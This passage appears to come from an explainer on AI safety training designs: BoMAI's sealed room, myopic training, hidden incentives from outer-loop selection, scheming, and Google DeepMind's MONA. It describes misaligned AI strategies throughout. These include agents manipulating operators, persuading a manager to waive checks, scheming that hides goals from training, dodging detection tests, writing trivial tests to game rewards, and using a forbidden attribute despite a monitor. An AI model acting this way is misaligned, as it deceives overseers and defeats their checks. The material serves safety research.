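where β is a number between 0 and 1 and S is the number of internal states the program has. (The 2019 version charged only for ℓ. The later one adds the second term because doubling the number of states is worth one extra cell.) With β at one half, a model that needs 20 more cells than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight. If the two predict the same things, it never makes up the difference.

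This works only if the dangerous models need more memory. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model uses more memory within an episode than a true model of the world does.

According to the eventual benignity theorem, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. This follows because BoMAI's chosen model becomes accurate in the long run and, with a small enough β, very probably ends up using no more memory than the true model. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses so little memory is benign.

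The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten control tasks from a public leaderboard, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk. For each task they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median, and used the width of its widest layer as a rough measure of memory. Tasks described by two to four variables needed widths between 8 and 24, while two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. Larger tasks do seem to need more memory, but difficulty matters too, since the last two tasks are versions of the same walking problem. A direct test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, and they found no data of that kind. They present the exercise as a sign that researchers could test the assumption, which seems a fair description.

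### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that BoMAI's plans are safe after some episode, but it doesn't specify which one, and it could be the hundredth or the trillionth. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that such a result allows things to go wrong any finite number of times before then, and assumes that people get through those episodes without a disaster. The comment was about an earlier version of the prior, but it applies equally to the published one.

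Cohen and colleagues reply informally that BoMAI should be safe much earlier. The agent will quickly learn that opening the door stops the reward, and the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. Planning to take over anything outside requires a detailed picture of a world the agent never sees directly, which should take far longer to form. This is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge. But a language model already trained on the internet would enter the room with a detailed picture of the outside world and no experience of the door, whereas the argument relies on the agent learning about the door first.

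The theorem also doesn't provide a safe value for β. In the discussion of the earlier prior, Cohen suggested starting with a β so small that the severe penalty would make the agent useless rather than dangerous, then raising it. This is sensible, but nobody would know in advance where to stop.

No one can run the algorithm either, which Cohen and colleagues call "wildly intractable". The proofs require one of BoMAI's candidate models of the world to be true, so BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. It would also have to compare every possible course of action. With only two options per step, a 100-step episode has 2¹⁰⁰ action sequences, or about 10³⁰. Cohen and colleagues compare their work to minimax, the idealized method for playing games such as chess, which came long before programs that could play well.

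The comparison is reasonable for the room, which any developer could imitate in some form, but weaker for the prior. Developers of neural networks don't choose a world-model from a list by formula, so there is no obvious place to put β. An agent built today could have BoMAI's sealed room without its protection against valuing the stored reward.

### Answers that satisfy the operator

Inside the room, BoMAI earns reward for convincing the operator, so its answers need to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. In the forum discussion, Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent does better to say no, because an operator who believes the truth will press the button and leave. With nine steps remaining, the agent could lose up to 9 points by telling the truth. Ending the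 episode when the door opens keeps the agent from wanting outside power, but it also gives the agent a reason to keep the operator in the room. Wei Dai also suggested giving one reward for the entire episode, at whatever moment the operator chooses. Cohen agreed that this would work, with the reward itself ending the episode.

That change removes the reason to detain the operator, but the incentive to mislead the operator remains. Another commenter concluded that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator, because manipulation would be an easier way to get the maximum reward. Cohen expected manipulation to be harder than most tasks. He proposed adding a second person who watches the operator and can cancel the rewards if anything looks suspicious.

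Cohen and colleagues consider deception tolerable because it doesn't lead to catastrophe, so people can find the fault and try again. A cancer researcher could take a proposal out of the room, test it in a laboratory, and return as a better judge of the next one. In the next episode, the researcher could ask for the best argument against the new proposal. Wei Dai objected that BoMAI would also choose this argument for how convincing it sounds, so it would need its own rebuttal, and so on. With three plausible replies to each argument, five rounds produce 243 lines of argument to check. Where laboratory tests are possible, they are a better safeguard than further argument, because their results don't depend on how persuasive the agent is.

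Two variants try to reward correct answers more directly. In one, two agents share the room and argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and the operator picks the winner. Earlier proposals for such debates left each agent with a reason to seize power and settle the question by force. Here, both agents lose if the door opens early. In the other variant, the operator listens to the agent, then states a probability p that some event will happen. The agent scores log p if it happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't, so informing the operator raises the score. The outcome becomes known only later and outside the room, which seems to give the agent a reason to influence events there. Cohen and colleagues address this by designing the agent to believe that its actions cannot influence the outcome.

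The operator also leaves the room with ideas from the agent. Wei Dai worried that an agent seeking high rewards might convince the operator of a false but gripping view of the world, which could then spread. Cohen answered that the agent gains nothing from the spread, so a disaster of this kind would be a coincidence. The lack of incentive makes such a disaster less likely, but an idea that completely convinces the operator is probably more likely than most to convince other people.

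Blackmail is easier to deal with. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. But it can act there only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

### What network access changes

The firm's purchasing agent has a mailbox and can make payments. Suppose the firm scores its work every Friday. If the agent persuades the finance manager on Monday to waive the checks, it settles more invoices for the rest of the week, so it has a reason to do this even if it doesn't care about the following week. Its access to email and payments violates the premise that its actions can't affect the outside world until its reward is fixed.

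In the two-plan example, suppose the firm scores the agent once a quarter and each plan earns per month what it previously earned per episode. Honest work brings in 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 and the power plan 6 + 10 + 10 = 26, so an agent that counts only the current quarter now prefers the power plan. In the sealed room, those amounts fell into three separate episodes, because the power arrived only after the door had opened.

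Shorter episodes help only if they end before the agent can gain control of its rewards, which can happen in seconds over a network. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step in a ten-step episode, or 8 in total. If the agent can gain control of the scoring program in one step, it earns nothing for that step and 1 for each of the other nine, or 9 in total. The gap over stored rewards also becomes a practical problem, because an agent on the firm's network might be able to change those rewards directly, whereas BoMAI would have to trick a person into arranging the tampering.

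A firm may also want the reward to depend on outside events, since on-time delivery of the valves is a better measure of a purchase than how sensible the order looked. Cohen suggested a similar use for BoMAI, in which a program reads the agent's text as the recipe for a protein, a laboratory makes the protein, and an instrument measures it and returns the reward. He added that this relies more heavily on the box's containment. The agent's output now has physical effects before anyone scores it, so the laboratory has to be inside the box, as the suppliers would have to be for a purchasing agent.

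### Scoring the work before it takes effect

The most useful part of the design for a general agent is that people finalize the evaluation before they let the output affect anything. Developers can impose this order as a design constraint without a sealed room or an intractable algorithm. MONA applies a related idea to each step of training.

At the firm, the agent would work on a copy of the order system and on saved web pages, since even a search request sends a message outside. Its emails, orders and payments would wait in a queue. A reviewer would score the batch, and a machine the agent cannot write to would record the score. The software would then release what the reviewer had approved and delete the rest.

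Nobody may change the score after the episode ends, even if an order goes badly. This is probably the hardest part to accept. If the firm uses December's deliveries to reward October's orders, the orders' effects on the outside world count toward the score again. The firm can still learn from a late delivery by telling the reviewers about it so that they judge the next batch better, as the cancer researcher would after a failed experiment.

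The full argument applies only if the agent cares just about the current batch. An agent that also cares about the next two would still prefer the power plan, and might hide it in orders that look harmless. Even then, the queue has some value, because a reviewer who notices a strange payment can stop it before the money leaves, whatever the agent's goals are.

Batches cost time. If the firm closes a batch every T hours and a review takes R hours, an output waits T/2 + R hours on average. A job with k exchanges with the outside world takes longer by

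k × (T/2 + R)

With one batch a day and a two-hour review, each email waits 14 hours, and a negotiation of six emails takes an extra 84 hours, or three and a half days. With a batch every two hours and a half-hour review, the extra time falls to nine hours, but someone has to review twelve batches a day.

A delay of three and a half days hardly matters for a three-year supply contract, but the same rule could be ruinous if the order system breaks down. Finding the fault might take 300 commands, each depending on the result of the last. At 14 hours each, they would take 175 days, so the agent has to run them on a sealed copy of the system and send only the finished repair through the queue. This arrangement suits reports, designs, software and draft contracts, because the agent can do most of the work before anything has to leave the room. It works badly for negotiations, which depend on the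 other side's replies, and not at all for trading by the second.

Daily batches would hide a large purchase split over six weeks, but a six-week batch may contain too many orders to read carefully at once, and the factory would run out of valves while waiting for it.

Competition puts pressure on any such delay. In a comment on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that people relying on BoMAI, whose answers merely look good, would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. Another commenter expected owners to switch off the restrictions and run the system continuously. Cohen replied that owners would leave the restrictions in place if they believed that removing them would wipe out humanity. That may be true of a laboratory with an obviously dangerous system, but a parts buyer whose competitor answers suppliers within a minute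 is unlikely to be thinking about human extinction.

A firm in that position might queue only large payments and new contracts, and let routine emails go out at once. This avoids most of the delay, but the containment argument no longer holds, because the agent can use a single open mailbox to influence its score before the reviewer has finalized it. The firm should at least keep the agent from reaching anything or anyone that could affect the score: the reviewers' mailboxes, the scoring program, and the finance manager who can waive the checks.

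## Myopic training and systems that look further ahead

Unlike BoMAI's designers, developers of neural networks can't write a system's goals directly. If they train the purchasing agent on one-hour episodes, it might end up with a goal that covers only the current hour, or with one that spans years and happens to produce good work within an hour.

People use "myopic" for three things that are easy to confuse. A training objective is myopic if it counts only the reward from the next step or the next few. A system's reasoning is myopic if the system chooses actions without considering their later consequences. Behaviour is myopic if its effects are short-lived, whatever produced it.

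A system's training objective, its reasoning and its effects can cover different lengths of time. A translation service may consider only the sentence in front of it, but if it mistranslates a penalty clause, the mistake can bind the firm for three years. Or an overseer might train the purchasing agent one email at a time, approving each according to how well it should serve the firm over the next year. The training objective then covers a single step, but the agent has to think about the whole year to predict what the overseer will approve.

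### The case for short-sighted reasoning

Much of the interest in myopia comes from a worry about deception. *Deceptive Alignment*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, describes a system that has a goal of its own, comes to understand what its training rewards, and learns that training will modify it if it scores badly. To preserve its goal, the system should score well for now and pursue the goal later, when training can no longer change it.

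Under this plan, the system gives something up during training in return for a larger gain afterwards. Evan Hubinger argued in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, LessWrong, 2019) that a myopic agent would have no reason to do this. He meant an agent that considers only how best to answer the question it has been given, so his argument concerns how the system reasons, not the length of its training episodes.

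Hubinger hoped that an overseer could verify this property by looking inside the model, because checking behaviour alone would require testing every possible input. Short-sighted reasoning might be visible in the model's structure, as a route through its picture of the world that its planning never uses. Suppose the purchasing agent forecasts when the valves will arrive. It should revise the forecast to match the delivery, but it should not delay the delivery to make the forecast correct. Any agent that cares about the world and keeps an accurate picture of it already has a one-way restriction like this, so Hubinger thought such restrictions might be fairly easy to find. Besides myopia, he thought developers would need a task that is safe to do well and a way to search for inputs on which the system misbehaves.

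In the comments, the researcher Abram Demski pointed out that an agent with a horizon of one second would consume all the world's resources in the first half second if this helped it in the next half second. A time limit works only if it is shorter than the time the agent needs to do damage, and nobody knows how long that is. Demski's objection is weaker if the agent's goal doesn't refer to a period of time.

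Hubinger developed that version in a later post, *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*. The agent's goal would concern only the action it produces. If asked for a three-year supply plan, it would try to write the plan that some trusted process would write. It could reason about all three years, because the trusted process would, but it wouldn't try to bring about any particular result. His usual example of a trusted process is an imaginary person who can question copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. Nobody could run such a process directly, so the agent would imitate it.

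Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that the work itself requires looking ahead, whatever happens inside the system. A design for a microscopic machine must have the right effects over hours and days, so something has to plan those effects. Another commenter, extending Yudkowsky's view, argued that deception and useful planning both come from reasoning about consequences, so an imitation good enough to reproduce the planning would also reproduce any deception. Hubinger agreed that an imitation of a deceptive process would deceive, but said people should choose a process that isn't deceptive. He also accepted that his imaginary person was probably not capable enough for the hardest tasks, and suggested more powerful targets to imitate.

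The disagreement is therefore about whether any process is both safe to imitate and powerful enough to be worth imitating. For the firm, a good human purchasing manager would probably qualify. It's much less clear what would qualify for the work Yudkowsky had in mind, which no person can do. Hubinger also guessed that the hardest part of his plan would be telling whether a model really had the safe kind of goal.

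A system with short-sighted motives may not act short-sightedly. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, distinguishes myopic reasoning from myopic training and explains that a time limit can fail to rule out deception. *Open Problems in Myopia*, another version of the post, gives an example in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, knowing that chance may swap their choices. Once they allow for the swap, cooperating earns 1 if the other agent cooperates and 0.5 if it defects, while defecting earns 0.5 or −1 in the same two cases. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, even though it cares only about its own immediate payoff. Similarly, a system that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might give something up now to benefit another moment because, for all it knows, it is in that other moment.

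### Ngo's objections to short-sighted training

Richard Ngo, who had doubted that separate services could compete with a unified agent, argued in 2020 that myopic training makes systems much harder to train without clearly making them safer.

Myopic training is difficult because someone has to judge each action before its results are known. Suppose the purchasing agent writes to a supplier about a late delivery. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the firm can give the email a reward of zero and wait. If the supplier offers a discount a few steps later, the firm rewards the agent then, and training passes some of the credit back to the email. With a horizon of one step, the overseer has to decide at once whether the email was a good idea. Ngo compared this with Go, where a program can learn from whether it won. He thought developers would have taken years or decades longer to build a program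 that plays better than people if they had first needed to understand the merits of every move.

He also argued that the length of the training objective doesn't determine how far ahead a system reasons. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. For any such set of scores, there is a long-term reward

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

under which a far-sighted learner prefers the same actions. Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The formula is a rearrangement of the standard rule that an action's long-term value equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best next action.

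Suppose the overseer gives 6 points for ordering valves from the usual supplier, which ends the job. Asking a competitor for a quote gets 9 points, because it leads to a cheaper order worth 10 points at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the equivalent reward for a far-sighted learner that asks is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, but the 10 points at the next step are worth 9 to it now. A myopic learner gets 9 points immediately. Both therefore ask for the quote, and both benefit from predicting where it will lead.

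The researcher Alex Turner replied that this equivalence proves too much. If an overseer scored actions by rolling dice, the formula would still supply an equivalent long-term reward, yet nobody would expect the resulting agent to seek power. Turner's point was that whether an agent seeks power depends on how the overseer chooses the scores. Ngo answered that an overseer who wants a competitive agent will have to score actions by their likely outcomes, which brings back the usual dangers.

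One of those dangers is manipulation. Ngo imagined an agent that learns to write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. The overseer can judge the opening paragraph only by predicting the rest of the book. If the book contains pro-AI propaganda, and the overseer predicts it in enough detail to be swayed, the overseer will approve the opening and reinforce the plan behind it. An overseer who predicts less precisely might not be swayed, but Ngo doubted that such an overseer could train an agent to build a rocket, which requires knowing months ahead which bolts the rocket will need. His example assumes that the overseer can predict most of a book from its first paragraph, whereas a human reviewer would be more likely to ask for an outline.

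Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, agreed with Ngo that short-sighted training is not especially likely to produce short-sighted reasoning. He defended it instead because a small error in a long-term reward can make a disastrous plan score highest, while a small error in approval seldom does, since the overseer would have to approve the steps leading to the disaster. In one experiment, a program that earned points in a boat race learned to drive in circles collecting them. An overseer approving each turn would not have approved the circling.

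The same applies to the agent that persuades the finance manager to waive the checks on large orders. An overseer who must approve the agent's email to the manager has to consider whether the persuasion is acceptable, but nobody has to if the firm rewards the agent for each invoice it settles. Ngo objected that an overseer who would notice the problem could equally give the agent a low reward. That is true in principle, but a firm that only counts invoices doesn't ask anyone to check for the problem.

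Shah also suggested that the overseer could watch a whole episode before scoring its individual actions. The overseer could then see the supplier's reply before judging the email, but the agent would also have time to influence the judgment. Ngo pointed out that if the first five emails mislead the overseer about how well the sixth turned out, the overseer will approve all six, and training will reinforce the deception much as a long-term reward would. MONA, a later training method, relies on an overseer's judgment of single steps.

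### How an outer loop brings back the future

A training objective can also stop being short-sighted without anyone changing the reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can change their own future inputs. A news service that tries to predict which articles people will click can get better at predicting, or it can change its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls the incentive to change readers hidden if the system wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Krueger and colleagues suspected that an extra layer of training could reveal such an incentive.

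Their simplest test for reinforcement learning is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects, and receives the following reward:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the reward at the current step but takes a full point off the reward at the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. If the agent gives the next step a weight of γ, cooperating is better when γ is above one half. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so the agent should defect. Cooperation counts as failing the test because it means the agent is giving up reward now for later reward that its training objective doesn't count.

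With ordinary training, the agents almost never failed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, it compares the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and makes small random changes to every learner's learning rate. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. In large populations with frequent comparisons, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each learner's objective still counted only the current step. Learners that happened to cooperate were in a better position at the next step, so population-based training kept more of them.

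This explanation covers comparisons made every few steps, but agents also failed when the outer loop compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues proposed a second cause, that an agent's current action is evidence of its previous one. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation tends to coincide with the good rewards that earlier cooperation produced.

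To separate the two causes, they ran two further experiments. In the first, an outer loop adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over the last T steps. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer timescale was responsible.

The second experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates what each action earns and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. Ten of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. Their estimates were misleading because they had mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting, so they were in effect comparing a reward of 0 with one of −1/2. These failures occurred only when Krueger and colleagues gave the agents an artificial bad memory of defecting and started them in the cooperative state. Otherwise, the agents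 always learned to defect. The result is evidence that short-sighted training can fail in this way, but weaker evidence that it often does.

In a companion test, the system had to predict two random numbers that were zero on average, so the best guess for each was zero. If it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the current squared error but removed the other number's variance from the next error, so it reduced the total error over the two steps if that variance exceeded 0.25. Ordinary training again did not lead the system to accept a larger error now for a smaller one later, but population-based training could.

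### A recommender that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues also built a small simulation of a news service, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the system chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing the top article makes that type of reader more interested in its subject. Readers who like what they see become more likely to return, so the audience shifts towards people the service already pleases. The system is trained only to predict the click.

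In 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, in which an outer loop compared 20 learners every ten steps and selected for accuracy. The outer loop improved accuracy faster, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster, and readers' interests moved further overall. Learners under the outer loop changed their audience less than the others did at low accuracy, and more only once accuracy rose above 60%. This suggests that a system has to be fairly good at the task before it can benefit from the incentive.

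The designers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how much real news services change their readers. Within a few hundred steps, the simulated audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The comparison is still informative, because both groups faced the same drift and the outer loop increased it.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. If an agent cooperates and then moves on, the next agent to arrive gets the benefit, and the outer loop scores the newcomer higher than the agent that cooperated. In the cooperation game, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although agents in populations of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the outer loop compared them after every step. All the Q-learning agents passed with context swapping.

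Context swapping did not help the news service. The copies of the environment drifted apart, so a learner moved to a new copy found readers who needed different recommendations. Swapping made learning harder when population-based training was not used, and when it was used, the readers changed about as much as they did without swapping.

A persistent agent would probably present the same problem. A firm with ten factories could rotate ten purchasing agents among them every day, so that none would benefit from a favour it had arranged at its last factory. But each agent would also lose its knowledge of the local suppliers, which is much of the reason for having a persistent agent. Rotation also gives no protection if the developer compares whole versions of the model. If version A runs all ten factories and version B runs ten others, the favours A's copies arrange still benefit A, whichever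 copy receives them.

### The episode that training actually uses

The outer loop in these experiments made the effective training period longer than its designers might have thought. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode, which is the unit designers have in mind (such as one game or one hour of invoices), from the incentivized episode, which is the period over which training pressures the system to earn reward. In the cooperation game, the intuitive episode stayed one step long, but the incentivized episode grew when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that worked over several steps.

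The length of the incentivized episode depends on which outcomes can affect the model's updates. Training can't directly punish a system for neglecting what happens in five trillion years, because nothing that happens then can affect an update made today. A system that gives up reward this month for the sake of distant galaxies will score worse than one that doesn't, and training will tend to correct it. The exception is a system that performs well in order to keep its goals intact and gain power later. Carlsmith calls this scheming, and it requires a goal that extends beyond the episode.

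He distinguishes two ways a beyond-episode goal could arise. In the first, the goal may develop independently of any strategic attempt by the system to do well in training. The purchasing agent might learn "keep the factory supplied" with no time limit, since an agent with that goal and an agent that cares only about the current hour may behave the same way for an hour. Training would favor the limited version only if the two goals sometimes conflict.

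The other way depends on the system understanding its training. If a system has almost any long-term goal, and knows that good scores will help it survive and gain influence, it has a reason to score as well as it can. Training that searches for high scores might therefore produce such a goal. Carlsmith points out that a very wide variety of goals would motivate high scores, so the search wouldn't have to find a particular one. It would, however, have to produce a system that understands its own situation in detail.

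Developers can test for the independent kind of goal by giving the agent choices that set its current score against later benefits. Suppose the firm scores the purchasing agent every Friday, and on Thursday the agent can spend an hour on a task that will save three hours later. In some trials the saving comes on Friday morning, before the score, and in others the following Monday. An agent that pursues only the week's score should accept the first offer and refuse the second. If it accepts both equally often, it may also value what happens after Friday, or it may just have a general habit of preparing ahead. Developers could repeat the test with unfamiliar tasks to separate these explanations, and could train the agent to refuse the second offer. Asking the agent whether it prefers a small reward now or a large one later would be easier but less informative, because its answer may not match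 what it does at work.

This approach is unlikely to work on a system that is already scheming, because if the system recognizes the test, it can refuse Monday's saving to avoid being modified and so keep its long-term goal.

### A week, a month or longer

Shah returned to the effect of short episodes in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026. He accepted that developers could easily train systems to be deceptive without meaning to, but he didn't expect them to run reinforcement learning over episodes a year long. He put the likely maximum at "a week or a month". The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, put it at a week in his written summary.

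Shah used this limit to predict that a system which learns to cheat during week-long episodes would look for ways to get a high score by the end of the week. Taking over the world would be a poor way to do that. A system would probably need goals with a much longer horizon to have a strong reason to seek large amounts of power. Shah said that no argument rules out deception learned on short tasks generalizing to long ones. He considers catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to work on, but not the default outcome.

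His prediction fits Carlsmith's account of the incentivized episode, in which pursuing goals beyond the episode normally reduces a system's reward. Week-long episodes still carry risk. An agent that cares only about Friday's score still has a reason to get the firm's checks waived on Monday, and one with a month has more time to use any access it gains. Such an agent would be less likely to lie low for years, so people would have a better chance of catching it early.

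The argument also depends on episodes staying short. Shah made his remarks before February 2026, and agents have taken on longer tasks since then. If episodes lengthened as quickly as the tasks METR measures, which reportedly double in length every 3.6 months, a one-month limit would grow to a year in about 13 months. But METR measures how long tasks take people, not how long training episodes last. OpenAI has discussed models that act over days or weeks, but it was describing systems in use, which doesn't show that the company trains on episodes that long.

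Real-world episodes can't lengthen quickly, because a year of purchasing takes a year to produce one result, however fast the computers are. Developers can shorten the wait by simulating the suppliers, or by ending the episode early and having an overseer estimate how well things will turn out. The second method weakens Shah's argument. If the firm ends each episode after a week and scores the agent on how well supplied the factory is likely to be next year, training favours systems that take next year into account. The agent may learn to care about the actual supply of parts or only about the estimate, and the length of the episode doesn't determine which.

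### Keeping track of what selects across episodes

Even for an agent that works for weeks, developers can keep a list of everything that determines which behaviour survives from one episode to the next. Besides the reward formula, the list would include the program that tunes learning rates, the person who picks the best of several trained versions, and the rule for choosing which records of past work are used in the next round of training.

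Retraining on records from deployment is easy to overlook because it may begin long after the original training has ended. Suppose the agent's developer trained it on one-hour episodes and now retrains it every quarter on records from firms that renewed their contracts. In 5% of the records, the agent has a habit of keeping supplier information in a form that only it can use. Firms with such an agent find it hard to leave, and 90% of them renew, compared with 60% of the rest. If each new version reproduces habits in proportion to the records it learned from, then after n rounds

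odds of the habit = (5/95) × (90/60)ⁿ

The habit reaches about 7% after one round and passes 50% after eight rounds, or two years. Renewals were never part of the reward, and the agent doesn't need to have planned anything. Even so, selection by renewal has made the incentivized episode for this habit at least three months long.

For each process on the list, the developer should record what it measures, over how long, and whether the agent can influence the measurement. The developer can then remove the processes it doesn't need. In the example, it could draw records from all customers, or have reviewers choose them by the quality of individual decisions without knowing who renewed. The drawback is that the selection would no longer use renewals, which contain information about whether the agent is useful. The developer could still use that information to improve the reviewers' instructions,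 but strong enough pressure to raise renewals would eventually influence the agent through the reviewers too.

The developer can also test the whole training process after each change. Krueger and colleagues designed their small games for this purpose, and a developer could build a similar one for purchasing, in which an agent can give up reward now for an advantage in a later episode. If a new tuning program makes agents do this more often, the training process probably selects across episodes. Passing the test is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since an agent can ignore such an opportunity in a toy game and still take one in a task it understands better.

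Selection can continue in a persistent agent without retraining. If the purchasing agent writes down which requests the finance manager approved and consults those notes before making the next one, the kinds of request that get approved will become more common. The notes also belong on the list, and the firm should be able to read and edit them.

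## Rewarding one step at a time: the MONA training method

One of Ngo's objections to one-step training was that someone has to judge each action before its results are known. In January 2025, a Google DeepMind group that included Rohin Shah, who had defended one-step training against him, tested a way to do this on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call the method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each step is trained only on its own score, but the overseer who gives that score considers how useful the step will be for the rest of the job.

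Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. The finance manager's waiver is an example, because the persuasion raises the reward only through the faster invoicing that follows. Overseers find such strategies hard to spot, because the early steps can look harmless and can also weaken the checks on later ones. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and then changing the reward. The researchers wanted a method that would work even if nobody noticed the hacking.

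### Three objectives compared

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step t that leads to the highest expected value of

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t) r(T)

where T is the last step of the episode and γ is again the weight of each step relative to the one before. One-step training keeps only r(t). MONA adds a second term to it:

r(t) + A(t)

Here A(t) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the job. The overseer may think as far ahead as they like, but mustn't base the estimate on what the action led to.

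In the earlier calculation, both the waiver and patient price negotiation were more attractive than settling invoices when the horizon was three steps. Suppose that asking a competitor for a quote, like obtaining the waiver, earns nothing now but 4 points over the next two steps. The overseer expects the quote to help the factory and gives it 2 points of approval, but sees no benefit in the waiver.

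| Action | Reward now | Reward over the next two steps | Approval | Ordinary total (γ = 1) | One-step total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle an invoice | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Persuade the manager to waive the checks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a competitor for a quote | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Ordinary training rewards the waiver and the quote equally, and one-step training rewards the invoice more than either. Only MONA rewards the quote most. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the waiver as a trick. But an overseer who thought that fewer checks would help the factory might give the waiver 2 points as well, and MONA would then encourage it.

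Many developers already reward individual steps, a practice called process supervision. But they usually train the agent to maximize the sum of those rewards, so a later reward can reinforce an earlier step. MONA instead reinforces each step using only that step's own reward.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which incentives MONA removes. They draw the training problem as a graph with arrows from each event to the events it affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward in its objective. In ordinary training, the action affects the current state and, through it, every later state and reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, the only rewards in the objective are the current one and the current approval, so the agent has a control incentive over those two and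 the current state, but not over any later state or reward.

The theorem is about the training objective, so it doesn't rule out a network acquiring longer-term goals in some other way. Under this objective, the agent also still has a reason to manipulate the approval itself, for instance by making a bad purchase sound promising.

### Tests that any program would pass

The first experiment modelled people relying on an AI system to help evaluate its own work. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for it. In a second step, it wrote a program to solve the problem. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but it wasn't told to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.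 Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

Ten runs used ordinary reinforcement learning and ten used MONA, with the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training let the reward for the program reinforce the choice of tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was cheating openly. When a problem called for sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent scored higher on the reward measured in training, but the MONA agent's programs did much better on a separate set of good tests that neither agent had seen.

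On the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, why MONA prevented this. A trivial test is still correct, so a grader that scored only correctness would give it full marks, and MONA training wouldn't discourage it. Lindner thought the grading model probably slightly favored thorough tests, although nobody had asked it to. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considered the grader a fair stand-in for a person who can't evaluate tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones strange.

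That is a reasonable defence, but it makes the result more conditional. MONA stops later rewards from making the first step of a hack attractive. If the overseer scores that step as highly as an honest one, the outcome depends on what the model tends to do anyway. The purchasing agent's overseer must therefore score the request for a waiver at least slightly lower than ordinary work.

The agent could also cheat within a single step by writing a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. It sometimes did this, more often under ordinary training, although the penalty for long programs discouraged it. MONA doesn't address this kind of cheating.

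### A forbidden attribute

In the second experiment, the same model handled invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

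A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Over five runs, the MONA agent came close to that limit. The ordinarily trained agent exceeded it, which means it kept using nationality despite the monitor. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

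The MONA agent did well even though nothing rewarded it for putting useful facts in the rewrite. This puzzled Filan. Lindner explained that the applications contained only five to ten relevant facts and the rewrite could be any length, so the agent could repeat nearly all of them. He expected the agent to do worse with long applications and short summaries unless the overseer also rewarded it for keeping the relevant facts.

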